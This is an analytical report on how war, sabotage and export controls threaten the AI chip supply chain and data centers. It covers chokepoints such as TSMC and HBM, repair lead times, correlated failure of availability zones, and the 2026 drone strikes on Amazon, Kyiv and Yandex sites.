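# Risks to AI infrastructure from war, terrorism, and trade restrictions on chip materials

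## What does AI run on, and where is it made?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are software that takes a great deal of physical equipment to train and run: specialized chips, the buildings that house them, and the power and data lines that serve the buildings. People in the field call the processing capacity of this equipment compute. A few companies make the chips, mostly in East Asia, and a slightly larger number own most of them, largely in the United States.

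That concentration leaves AI vulnerable to drones that wreck data centers, saboteurs who cut their power, and governments that ban exports of a metal or machine that chip factories need. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain, and in October Ukrainian drones knocked out three in Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

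How much such an event matters depends on which step of the supply chain it disrupts and who else can do the same job. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers or routes that losing one stops much of the output. The AI supply chain has several chokepoints, in different countries.

### From raw materials to a finished chip

The supply chain starts with refined metals and very pure chemicals. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical strategic materials, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 comparison of Chinese industry with that of the United States and its partners. Beijing has already restricted exports of some of these materials, including gallium, germanium and certain rare earths. The United States and its partners, which Rhodium defines to include Japan, the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan, lead in specialty chemicals. They effectively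 have a monopoly on photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits onto silicon. Each side can therefore hurt the other by restricting exports of the materials it dominates.

The most complex chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them, and one can weigh 165 tons. Other firms, including Tokyo Electron in Japan and KLA in the United States, make the machines for the remaining steps.

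Fabs are factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but hire a contractor to make them. For nearly all leading AI chips, that contractor is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The market research firm Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives a similar figure for TSMC of 72.5% in the previous quarter.

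Those percentages understate the problem, because they include chips for phones, cars and televisions. Huawei is the only sizable source of AI chips not made by TSMC. Its chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain and made up roughly 6% of all AI chips in 2025. Rhodium estimates that TSMC's capacity for its most advanced processes is more than 11 times the combined capacity of Huawei and SMIC at the best process they can run in volume. TSMC is investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its plants are still in Taiwan, within reach of any war over the island. Its rivals could not simply take over the orders, and its own advanced lines have no spare capacity either. TrendForce found two of TSMC's main process generations fully booked in the second quarter.

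AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and three companies make nearly all of it. SK Hynix held 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint figures in SamMobile (2026), which leaves most of the remainder to Micron of the United States. The two South Korean companies therefore supply about five-sixths of the world's HBM. Samsung's share had been 21% three months earlier, so buyers can evidently shift between suppliers quite fast, but this offers less protection when none of the three has spare capacity. Epoch judged HBM to be perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025.

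Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS, and memory makers ship their HBM to TSMC for it. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value in 2025. In a shortage, AI firms would therefore have almost no other customers to outbid for supply. Because chips still need packaging, a new fab in Arizona adds less security than it seems to unless packaging capacity is built alongside it.

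### From chips to a working data center

Server assembly is the least worrying link in the supply chain. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, has roughly 40% of the AI server market, TVBS News reported in the spring of 2026, but it has serious competitors. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Foxconn leads in racks of Nvidia chips, while two other Taiwanese firms, Inventec and Wiwynn, lead in servers built around custom chips. It adds that all three are expanding production in the United States and Mexico. Buyers also don't depend wholly on these contract manufacturers. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the research firm IDC, found that direct sales by contract manufacturers fell from 60.6% to 53.9% of server revenue in the year to the second quarter of 2026, as branded vendors gained share.

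The servers go into a data center, a building with its own power supply, cooling and network links. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, group the data centers in one area into a region and divide the region into availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centers designed to fail independently of the other zones, so that a fire or a burst pipe in one leaves the rest running. This design assumes that zones fail separately, but a war may damage several at once.

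SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is now the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI estimates that its computers can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling. The next largest are Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch bases its estimates on permits, company statements and satellite photographs of cooling equipment, and it expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

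Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a data center's cost from its power, at $38 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computer power: $26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned size in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It should reach 2,263 MW in 2028, which would cost about $86 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record size for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that builders go from empty land to a running facility in under two years.

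Even so, no single site holds much of the world's AI compute. The 99 sites Epoch tracks total 15.7 gigawatts and account for an estimated 46% of it. If the untracked sites get about as much computing from each watt, the world total is around 34 gigawatts. Colossus 2 then has roughly 4% of that, and the five largest sites together have about an eighth. Epoch's 90% range for the 46% estimate runs from 30% to 79%, so Colossus 2's share might be as low as 2% or as high as 6%.

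AI compute is far more concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the customs and production data behind Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure is less certain because smugglers have brought in somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) Within the United States, Texas has the most large sites, followed by Ohio and Virginia. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so an attack on a cloud provider's buildings can also cut off the models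 of the companies that rent from it.

Data centers have to get their electricity from nearby, so no country dominates the world supply, but the amount available varies widely between countries. Rhodium expects that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers, assuming they use American hardware. That is more than double the US figure. In the United States, slow grid connections and equipment backlogs limit new supply. Most data centers have diesel generators for power failures, but at some of the largest AI sites the generators cover much less than the full load.

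The network consists of optical fiber on land and cables under the sea. Corning of the United States, Prysmian of Italy and Sumitomo Electric of Japan are the established fiber makers, and the Chinese firms YOFC and Hengtong are significant rivals. American-aligned companies laid nearly 90% of new undersea cable between 2020 and 2024, and Chinese companies laid about 10%. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fiber as an ordinary server rack, so the data center boom has tightened the supply of fiber.

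### Losing stock and losing flow

Damage to this chain can reduce either the stock of AI chips already installed or the flow of new chips that arrive each year. A missile that hits a data center destroys stock. An earthquake or blockade that stops TSMC cuts the flow, but the installed chips keep working.

For the world as a whole, losing new deliveries of chips appears worse than losing installed ones, though the loss of installed chips is felt sooner. The compute sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If sales had always grown at that pace and no chip ever wore out, everything installed to date would equal about 13 months of deliveries at the current rate. That assumption is crude, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also finds that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. Losing all of Colossus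 2 would cost the world roughly two weeks of deliveries. Colossus 2 holds just under 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million.

If chip deliveries stopped for a year, chatbots would still work on the first day. But the world's AI compute would otherwise have grown to about two and a half times its size, so the world would end the year with only 40% of the compute it would have had. If a tenth of all installed chips were destroyed but the factories kept running, that figure would be 96%.

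These figures are averages, and the effects of a loss vary by owner and country. The owner of a ruined site has to find replacement chips when other buyers have already reserved the supply, and then rebuild. A country without access to the market may not recover at all. The Yandex sites that Ukraine hit in October housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace because it has little access to advanced chips.

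Damage to existing data centers and interruptions in the supply of new chips call for different remedies. Operators can limit the harm from damage by protecting buildings and keeping copies of data and models in another region, with spare capacity to run them. After the March strikes, Amazon could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged facilities, but most customers resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach. Backups cannot replace the chips that a stopped fab would have made. Preparing for a supply interruption requires reserves of materials, second suppliers and plants in other countries, all of which someone must pay for years in advance. Operators can also keep old chips in service longer while they wait for new ones, but this adds no compute.

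A power cut or a severed cable is a milder case. The chips survive and stand idle until the supply returns.

### What each threat can reach

War can disrupt every link in the AI supply chain, either directly or by closing the shipping routes between them. It is also the threat most likely to disrupt several links at once. Risk analysts call an event a common cause if it disables sites or suppliers that were supposed to be independent. A war in East Asia could do this to chip fabrication, memory production and packaging.

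Terrorists and saboteurs work on a smaller scale. In state-sponsored sabotage, a government uses agents or hired proxies and usually denies its part. These attackers can damage a single site or the lines that serve it, and data centers are large, fixed and hard to conceal. Stopping a whole industry is harder, but less so where one company makes up most of it.

Trade restrictions act on whatever crosses a border. The most common kind is the export control, a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods abroad or requires a license for it. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Export controls can't disable a chip that is already running, but governments can still restrict the servicing of installed chipmaking machines and remote access to installed chips. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to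 withhold spare parts and servicing from Chinese fabs, whose machines would then degrade and eventually fail. The US government is also considering whether to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute over the internet, which would cut off their access to chips that are already installed.

| Link | War | Terrorism and sabotage | Trade restrictions | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Yes, often through shipping routes | Limited | Yes, above all from China | Flow |
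| Chipmaking machines | Mostly through shipping | Single sites | Yes, including parts and servicing | Flow |
| Fabs, HBM and packaging | Yes, in Taiwan and South Korea | Single plants | Yes, on inputs and on finished chips | Flow |
| Server assembly | Partly; makers are spreading out | Single plants | Yes, on chips and servers | Flow |
| Data centers | Yes | Yes | Only replacements and remote access | Stock |
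| Electricity and network | Yes | Yes | Only equipment | Use of the stock |

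## How does an attack put a data center out of action, and for how long?

A data center can stop working with most of its servers intact, because losing any one of power, cooling or the network connection stops the service. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025), which maps how exposed 2,660 US data centers are to natural disasters and blackouts, counts these three systems as the most critical in the building.

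A server that loses power stops at once unless batteries and generators take over. If it loses its network connection, it keeps running, but nobody can reach it. Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, so AI racks are harder to cool because they draw much more power. A single AI rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator, gives off as much heat as 30 natural gas boilers, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency's summary of its 2026 research. By contrast, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), found that 76% of operators had no rack drawing even 30 kilowatts, about the output of one or two household boilers. If the cooling fails in an AI hall, the chips have to shut down within minutes or they overheat.

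Fire, smoke and water can do more harm than the original damage. Smoke leaves a residue that can corrode circuit boards weeks later. Water from sprinklers and hoses ruins electronics that the fire never reached. Firefighters also want the power off before they spray water near live equipment, so undamaged halls go dark too. Amazon's description of the March strikes on its Gulf sites, which Haranas (2026) quotes in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, includes structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fire suppression. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

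Outages can also start off site. Data Centre Solutions reports that failures in outside power supply, network links and cloud services play a larger role in the 2026 outage analysis by the Uptime Institute, an industry research body. These outages are usually shorter because nothing inside the building needs replacing.

### Why repairs take months or years

Engineers can't start repairs until someone has confirmed that the fire is out, the structure will hold and no unexploded weapon lies in the wreckage. Burned batteries, fuel and plastics may also have left toxic residue. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British charity that studies war and the environment, describes these pollution risks as poorly understood, which makes it hard to predict how long a clean-up will take. Engineers then have to test the equipment that looks undamaged. These steps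 might take days after a contained fire, or months if part of the building has collapsed.

Repairs then have to wait for new equipment, which takes longer to arrive because of the AI building boom. The official figures in the table come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), an International Energy Agency report that relies here on data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The rest come from *Supply chain* (2026), a market review by the construction consultancy Linesight.

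| Equipment | Delivery time for a new order | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years on average | World | Spencer and Singh |
| Large generators | 100 to 105 weeks | Americas | Linesight |
| Switchgear and battery backup systems | Mostly 30 to 40 weeks | Americas | Linesight |
| Cooling plant | 20 to 43 weeks | World | Linesight |
| Gas turbines, for sites that make their own power | About 5 years | World | Spencer and Singh |

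An owner can order all the replacement equipment at once, so the reopening date depends on whichever essential item takes longest to replace. Suppose a fire ruins a site's cooling plant and backup generators. New cooling plant might be running within a year, while new generators would take about two. But the owner could rent smaller generators, or run without full backup for a while, and reopen a year earlier than if it waited for the new ones.

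Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the grid and the servers, take so long to replace partly because manufacturers build few large ones to the same design. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation, gives an average of about 1.3 units per design. A spare from another site seldom fits, and the largest transformers are hard to move because they weigh around 400 tons. Buyers waited only months in 2020, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the US shortage to last through 2030.

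Estimates of the wait for transformers and switchgear vary widely. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Size probably explains much of the disagreement. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* reports that by mid-2025 small distribution transformers took about 30 weeks, while power transformers averaged 128. For one common type of switchgear, McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* reports waits of up to 80 weeks in North America. This is about twice Linesight's figure, but McKinsey gives the worst case and Linesight a typical range.

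The wait for replacement AI chips depends mostly on the buyer's place in the queue. Spencer and Singh expect the shortage of AI memory to last until at least late 2027, and they report that memory inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' a year later. They cite estimates that HBM production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Re-equipping a ruined 100 MW site would take about a day and a half of production at that rate. The factories could easily make that much, but other customers have already reserved their output.

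Large companies can get around some of these queues. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and it could send equipment meant for a new site to a damaged one, which a company with only one or two data centers couldn't do. This would help Amazon's customers in the damaged region, but it would delay the new site, so it wouldn't add to the world's total compute.

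Rebuilding even a completely destroyed site need not take much longer than building a new one, and Epoch AI found that builders go from empty land to a running facility in under two years. However, those builders ordered their equipment well ahead and were not working under attack. While attacks continue, contractors may refuse to send crews, insurers may withdraw cover, and few owners would want to install new servers in a building that might be hit again. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery from the start, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported, and the company was still replacing equipment in September. At the end of October, CEOBS was still citing warnings of further attacks on data centers.

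### Why backups can fail together

Because repairs are this slow, users depend on existing spare capacity. Operators install more equipment at a site than it needs. A site that needs four generators might have five, and the most cautious owners duplicate the whole power and cooling system. This works well against breakdowns but less well against a fire or an explosion, because the spare equipment is in the same building or next door.

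Availability zones put more distance between the copies. Amazon has at least three zones in every region, all within 100 kilometers of each other, according to Fortune (2026). Data crosses that distance in under a thousandth of a second, so a customer can keep live copies in several zones and carry on if one fails. But in a war, a single attack could hit several zones this close together.

A copy in another region is much safer, because regions are usually hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart. But it costs extra and may lag slightly behind the original, and customers have to arrange it themselves. Many don't, because zones are supposed to make the loss of a whole region very unlikely.

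A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the zones failing independently. Take a region with three zones, each with a 1% chance of loss in any year, and assume that the loss of one has no bearing on the others. The yearly chance of losing two or more is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, or about once in 3,400 years. Now add a 5% chance each year of a war in which each zone has a 50% chance of loss. If the war happens, the chance of losing two or more zones is:

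3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5

War therefore adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which brings the yearly total to about 2.5%, or once in 40 years. That is more than 80 times the original figure. (The 5% and the 50% are made-up numbers, not estimates for any real country.)

Part of the increase comes from war raising each zone's yearly chance of loss from 1% to about 3.5%. But an analyst who used 3.5% and still treated the zones as independent would put the chance of losing two or more at only 0.35%, about a seventh of the right answer. The rest of the risk comes from the common cause, because when one zone is lost, the others are probably under attack too.

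For the same reason, extra zones nearby add less protection than they seem to. In this example, war destroys all three zones about once in 160 years. With six zones in the same region, it would destroy all of them once in 1,280 years. If the three extra zones were in a second region with an unrelated 5% risk of war, the owner would lose all six in the same year only once in 25,600 years. That last figure doesn't hold if both regions are within range of the same enemy, because their risks are then related.

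Surviving zones also need enough spare machines to take over the work. If three zones share a load equally, each can use at most two-thirds of its capacity so that any two can carry the full load when the third fails. For one zone to carry everything alone, each would normally have to leave two-thirds of its capacity idle, which is expensive with AI chips. An expert quoted by Fortune warned that losing several data centers even within a single zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

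### Training stops, but serving can move

AI companies use data centers to train new models and to run finished ones for users, and an attack affects these two uses differently.

A large training run uses thousands of chips, usually at one site, for a single job. Each chip does its share of a calculation, then all of them exchange results before the next step begins, so losing a few chips can stall the whole job. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a full record of the model's current state. They often have to restart from one, because parts fail all the time in a cluster this size. With hourly checkpoints, a sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average. But an attack that destroys the building holding the only checkpoints erases the entire run, which may be months of work.

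Finding somewhere to resume the job is harder. It needs a similar number of chips in one place, with very fast links between them, and the few sites that large are already busy. The company can wait, displace another job or use a smaller cluster. A job with 60 days left on 100,000 chips would take at least 120 days on 50,000.

Serving a model is easier to move than training one, because each copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips, often no more than a rack, and companies run many copies at different sites. When a site fails, software can redirect its users to another site that has the model and spare chips. Suppose a company serves its users from ten equal sites, each running at 85% of capacity. If it loses one, the other nine run at 94% and most users notice nothing. If it loses two, demand exceeds the remaining capacity by about 6%, and the company has to slow its service, ration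 it or turn users away.

In practice, there may be little spare capacity. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner firm called Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce capacity for serving AI models is. A developer with its own training clusters could also pause training and use those chips to serve customers. Its users might then hardly notice the attack until months later, when a new model arrived late.

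### What is gone for good

Companies should rarely lose a finished model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a single drive, so keeping copies on several continents costs very little. Customer records and training data can be far larger, so owners are more tempted to keep them in one place. Some of Amazon's Gulf customers lost data they had stored that way. Amazon has not said how many, or how much they lost, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

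Destroyed chips are also a permanent loss for the world, even if their owner soon buys more, because the replacements would otherwise have gone to someone else. The loss is greater for new chips, which had years of work ahead of them, than for chips a year from retirement. Some chips exposed to smoke or water may still work after cleaning and testing.

Most other losses are temporary, though recovery is sometimes slow and expensive. The owner can rebuild the hall and replace the cooling plant and transformers. A training run with a checkpoint stored elsewhere can resume once the company finds enough chips.

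## What have the attacks of 2026 destroyed?

Early in its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia hit a Ukrainian government data center with a missile. By October 17, 2026, NBC News had counted at least 27 attacks on data centers, and Ukrainian drones struck one more in St. Petersburg the next day.

The count covers very different events. Two of the Kyiv targets were in ordinary office buildings, while the Kaluga campus of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, is a 63 MW facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Even Kaluga is small by AI standards, since the computers in Colossus 2 can draw about 20 times as much power.

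So far the attacks have interrupted services that millions of people use, wrecked equipment that takes months to replace, and permanently destroyed some customer data. The known damage to AI is smaller. No owner has reported losing a large cluster of AI training chips, and Yandex says its three supercomputers were not damaged.

### Amazon in the Gulf

Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran. Early reports differed on the number of damaged sites, but according to Amazon's statements there were three, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

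The number of buildings greatly understates the loss. Amazon said in a September 15 update that customer data in one UAE availability zone and in every zone in Bahrain was permanently lost, the independent Russian outlet Meduza reports in *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. In the other two UAE zones, engineers had still not finished recovering data six months after the strikes.

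The damage reported in March doesn't fully explain the loss of every Bahrain zone, because one damaged site there should have left the other zones working. Further damage later in the spring could explain the rest, and so could power or storage systems that the zones shared. Spreading copies over several Bahrain zones didn't protect customers. A customer with one copy in Bahrain and another in the worst-hit UAE zone lost both, even though the copies were in different countries.

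Repairs to the buildings have also been slow. In mid-September, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the forum user BenLurkin (2026) reposted as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*. Amazon had told clients to move their data to other regions during the repairs and had given no completion date. It was probably under less pressure to finish quickly once most customers had resumed work elsewhere.

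The March strikes hit general cloud services and have affected AI mainly through investment plans. In May 2025 the UAE's leaders unveiled a data center complex in Abu Dhabi that would need 5 gigawatts of power. Officials said that OpenAI would be its first tenant and would eventually take a fifth of the capacity. That share is one gigawatt, about 80% of the size of Colossus 2. By mid-September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease, and the Emirati authorities were reviewing the whole plan. The deal may have stalled partly for other reasons, but if the project shrinks or moves, the strikes will have displaced far more AI computing than they destroyed.

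Microsoft, Oracle and Google also run data centers in the region, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that none of them can reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't happen again. The cost of insuring such sites against war has risen.

### Kyiv in September

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), reported an overnight attack on the De Novo data center in Kyiv on September 18. It quoted a military expert who expected the attack to seriously harm Ukraine's processing of intelligence data.

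Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Neither man is a neutral source, and the civilian losses are better documented.

The heaviest run of strikes lasted from September 23 to 25. On the first day, Russian forces damaged data centers that housed equipment for the companies UTELS and Pavutyna, and about 100,000 Kyiv households had trouble getting online. A strike also damaged a major exchange point where internet providers pass traffic to one another, interrupting service as far away as Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi. The next night's strikes destroyed a data center used by the web hosting company MiroHost and damaged the equipment of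 another host, CityHost.UA.

Datagroup and Cosmonova were hit next. Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova had to shut down its data center, which took several television channels off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Meduza dates that strike to September 26, a day later than The New Voice of Ukraine does. Both companies said their customers' data was safe. Cosmonova had kept copies in several places.

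Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, so no single building carries much of the country's traffic. Providers there think Russia probably can't shut down the whole network. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting, expects the strikes to raise prices, because providers have to repair or replace what they lose. The sites hit in Kyiv mostly handled internet traffic, websites and broadcasts, so the attacks there are little evidence of how a strike would affect AI work.

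### Five Russian sites in eleven days

Ukraine described its October strikes as retaliation. The dates below come from an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Information about the state of the Yandex sites comes from company statements in Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) and Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

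| Date | Site | Owner or main user | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | All operations stopped |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Whole site offline |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank | Site unfinished; damage undisclosed |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | Damage undisclosed |

The Yandex strikes caused outages far beyond the company, because many Russian businesses keep their data on its servers. People couldn't order taxis or food, make payments or check their email. The property site CIAN, the supermarket chain Magnit and the fast-food chain Vkusno i Tochka relied on Yandex's infrastructure. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed sessions. The disruption also reached other countries where Yandex operates, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers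 Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

Yandex had practiced for a smaller loss, regularly shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five. If all six were the same size, a company planning for the loss of one could run each at up to five-sixths of its capacity. If it then lost three, the remaining three could carry only 60% of that maximum load. Yandex was somewhat better off because part of its Kaluga data center kept running, but its cloud business, Yandex Cloud, still went into emergency mode after the third strike. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that it had run out of spare capacity.

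Being far apart didn't protect the sites either. The three sites are roughly 200 kilometers or more from one another, at least twice the greatest distance between Amazon's zones in a region. Ukrainian drones reached both Balakovo and St. Petersburg, which are about 1,400 kilometers apart.

Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors, including VK Cloud. Within a week, drones hit a data center serving VKontakte, a social network in the same corporate group as VK Cloud. The group has said little about the damage, so it isn't clear whether VK Cloud's customers were also affected.

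The sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The figure comes from the newspaper's own article of October 12 and so probably covers only the three Yandex sites. The strikes on those sites put at most that share out of action, because the Kaluga site never shut down completely.

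**Lost data.** A month after the strikes, Yandex said it had restored access to all but 2.84% of customer data in its cloud and could not restore the rest. The lost data might be about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). That much space could hold 50,000 copies of a trillion-parameter AI model. The estimate treats the 2.84% as a share of everything in Yandex Cloud, but The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the loss smaller.

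Yandex blamed the data loss on severe equipment damage and on customers who had made no backups. It said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. This explanation serves the interests of Yandex, which changed its user agreement on the day of the third strike to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks. It also fits what happened in the Gulf, where customers lost data they had not copied elsewhere. Yandex has since made backups the default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

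**Repairs.** Experts quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant thought replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. Most of those in the Associated Press report expected months, if not years. The estimates may differ because they cover different work. Six months is plausible for servers, cooling and switchgear, particularly if Yandex can take parts from other sites, but optimistic if the fires ruined large transformers or generators, which take much longer to arrive even for buyers who aren't under sanctions. Yandex has not published a list of what it lost, but it has withdrawn its revenue forecast for the year.

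**Balakovo.** Ukrainian drones hit the data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its two leading AI developers, has been building in Balakovo since 2021. The project has a budget of 122.2 billion rubles ($1.4 billion) and should be complete in 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026). Satellite data showed several fires in the city after the attack. The regional governor said the drone strikes had killed one woman and damaged several homes.

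Sberbank said all its services were working normally. But the data center was still under construction and probably carried little of the bank's traffic, so the services would have kept running even if the building had burned down. The lack of disruption therefore doesn't prove that Sberbank protects its sites better than Yandex does, although KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reported that some commentators took it as proof.

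### Warning, air defense, copies and chips

Amazon had about a day between the outbreak of war and the first drones. Yandex had almost three weeks after Russia's strike on De Novo to prepare for a retaliatory attack. Even three weeks is too little time to build new data halls or install much spare equipment, and it is short even for copying data. Moving 100,000 terabytes over one long-distance link at 400 gigabits per second takes about 23 days.

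Yandex also couldn't have known which 100,000 terabytes it was about to lose. If Meduza's estimate is right, Yandex's cloud holds about 35 times that much. A large cloud company has many network links, but they are busy with ordinary traffic. Customers who wait until a war reaches data centers before copying their files can therefore expect to save the most important ones and perhaps not much else.

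Air defenses failed to protect data centers in all three places. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough of them to cover such a big country. But it isn't clear why those near the Yandex sites failed. Ukraine is short of American Patriot interceptors because the United States used so many in its war with Iran, the same war that damaged Amazon's sites. The shortage can explain only part of the damage in Kyiv, since Patriots mainly stop missiles and Russia also used drones.

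Both governments acted after the first losses. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced extra protection for data centers on September 25, the third day of the heavy strikes on Kyiv. In the week after the Yandex strikes, Russia's digital ministry was in talks with the military about protecting data centers. An August decree also lets the Russian state take over management of poorly protected facilities.

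Ukraine and Russia differ most in where they keep copies of their data. Ukraine stores critical data on servers in allied European countries, which has limited the harm from Russian attacks. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that Ukrainian firms were moving more data abroad after the September strikes. Russia's policy of "digital sovereignty" requires companies to keep data at home. Reiners argues that keeping all of it in one country makes Russia's data easier to take down.

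This explains the outages well, but the lost data less well. With half its data centers damaged, Yandex had few places to send the work, while Amazon's customers could move to regions on other continents. But customers who had backed up their files with Yandex kept those files, even though the policy barred sending copies abroad. In Kyiv, Datagroup and Cosmonova relied on copies at several sites, and nothing in their statements suggests that those sites had to be in another country.

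The October attacks didn't fully test the risk of storing backups in the same country. Three of Yandex's six data centers had escaped attack as of October 12, and a longer campaign could have reached the backups too. A copy in Poland or Germany is safer from Russia than a second copy in Kyiv, because Russia would have to attack a NATO country to destroy it.

Russia also suffered more than Ukraine because it depends heavily on one company. Strikes on three Yandex sites disrupted banks, shops and courts across the country, while strikes on at least half a dozen Kyiv providers caused temporary and mostly local outages. Russia could keep its storage rules and still reduce this dependence by spreading data among more companies, although larger companies usually have more money for backup sites.

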